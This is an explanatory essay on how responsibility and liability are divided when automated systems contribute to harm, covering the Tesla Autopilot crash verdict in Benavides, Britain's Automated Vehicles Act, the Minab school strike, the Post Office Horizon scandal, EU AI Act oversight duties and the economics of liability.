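A jury had to divide responsibility for a crash between the driver and the carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster than Autopilot's limit of 45 miles per hour, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

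The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists facts that count against both the driver, McGee, and the company, Tesla. McGee accepted that watching for stop signs was the driver's job, and could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, 11 seconds before reaching it at the car's speed. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. Tesla's manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but its software allowed it on roads like this one. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and often got Autopilot back by stopping and shifting into Park, then back into Drive. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict McGee's use of the feature.

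The victims' own experts accepted that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot, since drivers look at phones in every kind of car. No one can test what he would have done with the feature off, but the jury could judge whether Tesla had designed and sold the system with reasonable care.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. These percentages are a judgement about fault. The jury could not have derived them from the causes of the crash alone, because either an attentive driver or a car that braked in time might have prevented it entirely. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that the main complaints were that Tesla failed to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and did too little to check drivers' attention. Tesla had far more control over these things than McGee did, so the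 verdict gives him most of the blame without also making him take the blame for Tesla's failures.

Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the award in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The appeal was pending when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce last updated *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) in July 2026.

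*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that the three safeguards the victims wanted were neither customary nor widely available in 2019: limits on where Autopilot works, a camera that checks the driver's attention, and braking for hazards outside the lane. Braking for hazards outside the lane could also make cars brake for imaginary hazards and cause other crashes. This is a serious objection to requiring that kind of braking, but a weaker objection to limiting Autopilot to the roads specified in Tesla's own manual.

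The case also shows how much a court depends on the company's records. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the trial judge penalised Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims did not exist. Most such disputes never reach a verdict. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla reached a confidential settlement that September over a fatal crash into a fire engine. A settlement can compensate a family quickly, but other drivers and engineers learn little from it.

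### A law that decides in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible for what. It applies to vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, and the standard for authorisation must require them to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes on continuing responsibility for how each vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is not guilty of an offence for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for other things, such as insurance and seat belts. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

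Autopilot needs a driver who is watching, so under the Act McGee would have been an ordinary driver and the immunity would not have protected him. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could mislead people into thinking it drives itself. The offence addresses the confusion between assistance and automation that the Florida case was partly about.

The difficulty is the handover from car to driver. A car can issue a "transition demand", after which the user-in-charge has a set period to take control and then becomes liable again. If that period is too short for some drivers, the law will again make them take the blame for the machine's failures when they understand least about the road. Simulator studies suggest that a limit based on the average takeover time would have this effect. The Act requires the transition period to be long enough for a safe handover, so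 much will depend on the detailed rules. The government has planned full implementation for the second half of 2027.

### The school in Minab

Nobody has publicly assigned responsibility for a much deadlier case. As the US-Israeli war on Iran began in February 2026, a strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes how Maven, a targeting system that Palantir supplies, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

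The companies' statements don't settle the question. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision.

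Each explanation would make different people responsible. If an old database entry still listed the school as a military building, whoever should have updated it is at fault, and even a program that worked perfectly could have passed the mistake on. If a commander ignored a warning, the commander knew about the warning and had control. If the system ranked targets faster than staff could verify them, the people who set that pace deserve much of the blame, even though somebody else approved the strike.

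The pace alone doesn't prove that the checks were careless. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 20 teams working in parallel (an invented figure) would have had nearly half an hour per target. To judge the checks, outsiders would need to know how many people checked the targets, what they could see and how often they rejected one. Without that information, "a human makes the final decision" identifies who held the task but doesn't show that this person could have discovered the mistake, which the tracing condition requires.

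### When courts presume that the computer worked

In the Post Office scandal, British courts spent more than a decade blaming people for a machine's errors. From 1999 the Post Office ran its branches on Horizon, an accounting system from the company now called Fujitsu. Bugs in Horizon could make a branch appear short of money. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran branches, of theft, false accounting and similar offences. Many of these cases relied on Horizon data. Some sub-postmasters went to prison, and others lost their homes and savings.

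A change in the law in 1999 made this easier. Until then, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts returned to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The Law Commission, which had recommended the repeal, thought most computer errors were either obvious or due to wrong data. The old rule was also a nuisance when nobody had reason to doubt the machine.

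The presumption is flawed because a system that rarely fails can still have failed in most of the cases that reach court. Suppose that among 10,000 branches in a year, 20 sub-postmasters steal and the software creates false shortfalls at 50 other branches. The software is right about 99.5% of branches. But only 20 of the 70 branches with shortfalls have a thief, so an accused sub-postmaster is more likely than not to be innocent. The figures are invented, but the effect arises whenever theft is rare and the system's mistakes look like theft.

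Sub-postmasters could rebut the presumption that the computer was working correctly only with evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known bugs. Many sub-postmasters were also told that nobody else was having problems, although people inside both organisations knew that others were. The scandal therefore resulted from dishonesty as much as from faulty software.

In 2019 the High Court found that the Post Office's Horizon system had contained bugs capable of causing false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. The presumption that computers work correctly was still law when the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence, from January to April 2025, on changing it. A reasonable replacement would require anyone relying on computer evidence to disclose the system's known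 faults, its change history and who could alter its data. Courts could exempt undisputed routine evidence, such as text messages.

### Laws that require human oversight

The EU's AI Act is meant to help people catch a machine's mistakes before they end up in court. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

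The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A developer could provide a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias, and overseers could still miss 60% of errors. Crick cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argued that these policies often expect people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and can give false reassurance about a flawed system.

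Britain's parliamentary human rights committee reached a similar view in September 2026. According to Crick, its report finds that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement, and that reviewers must be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the machine. Even that may not be enough, because many doctors in the heart-sound experiment formed a correct view and then abandoned it.

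The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also objects that large developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee thinks those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it, and recommends a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. The government is free to reject these recommendations.

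### How liability changes behaviour

Economists usually defend liability as a way to make people take precautions. Suppose a camera that monitors drivers costs $50 per car and prevents $100 of harm over the car's life. The camera is worth installing, but a company that pays for only a third of the harm would spend $50 to save $33.

A company's share of the losses across all crashes can be much smaller than a third. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who bears most of the fault recovers nothing. If four crashes in five harm only such drivers, and the company pays a third of the loss in the fifth, it pays less than 7% of the total. Punitive damages partly make up for this. In Benavides, Tesla's bill was about 1.9 times the victims' assessed losses. At that ratio, the company's share in this example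 would be 38%. If punitive damages were capped at three times the compensation Tesla owes, as the three attorneys general want, the share would be about 26%. So an award that looks enormous in one case may still leave a company paying for less harm than its product contributes to.

The Chamber fears the opposite mistake, that a carmaker might leave out a feature that prevents more deaths than it causes. A carmaker can owe huge damages for a crash that its technology failed to prevent, but nobody pays it for the crashes the technology did prevent. The risk is greatest for features that only add protection, such as emergency braking, and smaller for one like Autopilot, which may also lead drivers to look away.

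Individual liability can also distort decisions by leading people to follow a machine they think is probably wrong. If accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one would harm a patient equally, a doctor should override the AI whenever it is more likely wrong than right. But if a wrong override would cost the doctor four times as much in court as a wrong acceptance, the doctor is legally safest overriding only when at least 80% sure the AI is wrong. A doctor who is 70% sure will then follow it. Bernstein's warning about jurors makes such an imbalance in liability plausible.

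*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* describes the concern that clinicians who share responsibility with developers and hospitals will feel less accountable and check the AI's advice less carefully.

Organisations can reduce their liability without reducing their errors. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Brian Sheppard, a law professor, who thinks such research can help hospitals decide which workflow to require of their doctors. Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. Patients may gain if doctors make an independent assessment, but a hospital that changes only its description of the work will get fewer complaints without preventing any injuries.

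Clear liability works best when it falls on someone who can measure the risk and reduce it. The American rule that doctors are liable for all harm from AI is very clear, but it gives them no new way to detect a wrong answer. If the AI became twice as likely to be wrong, the rule would be just as clear, and a patient who trusts the advice only because the doctor is liable for it would trust it just as much. That trust is therefore unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' test.
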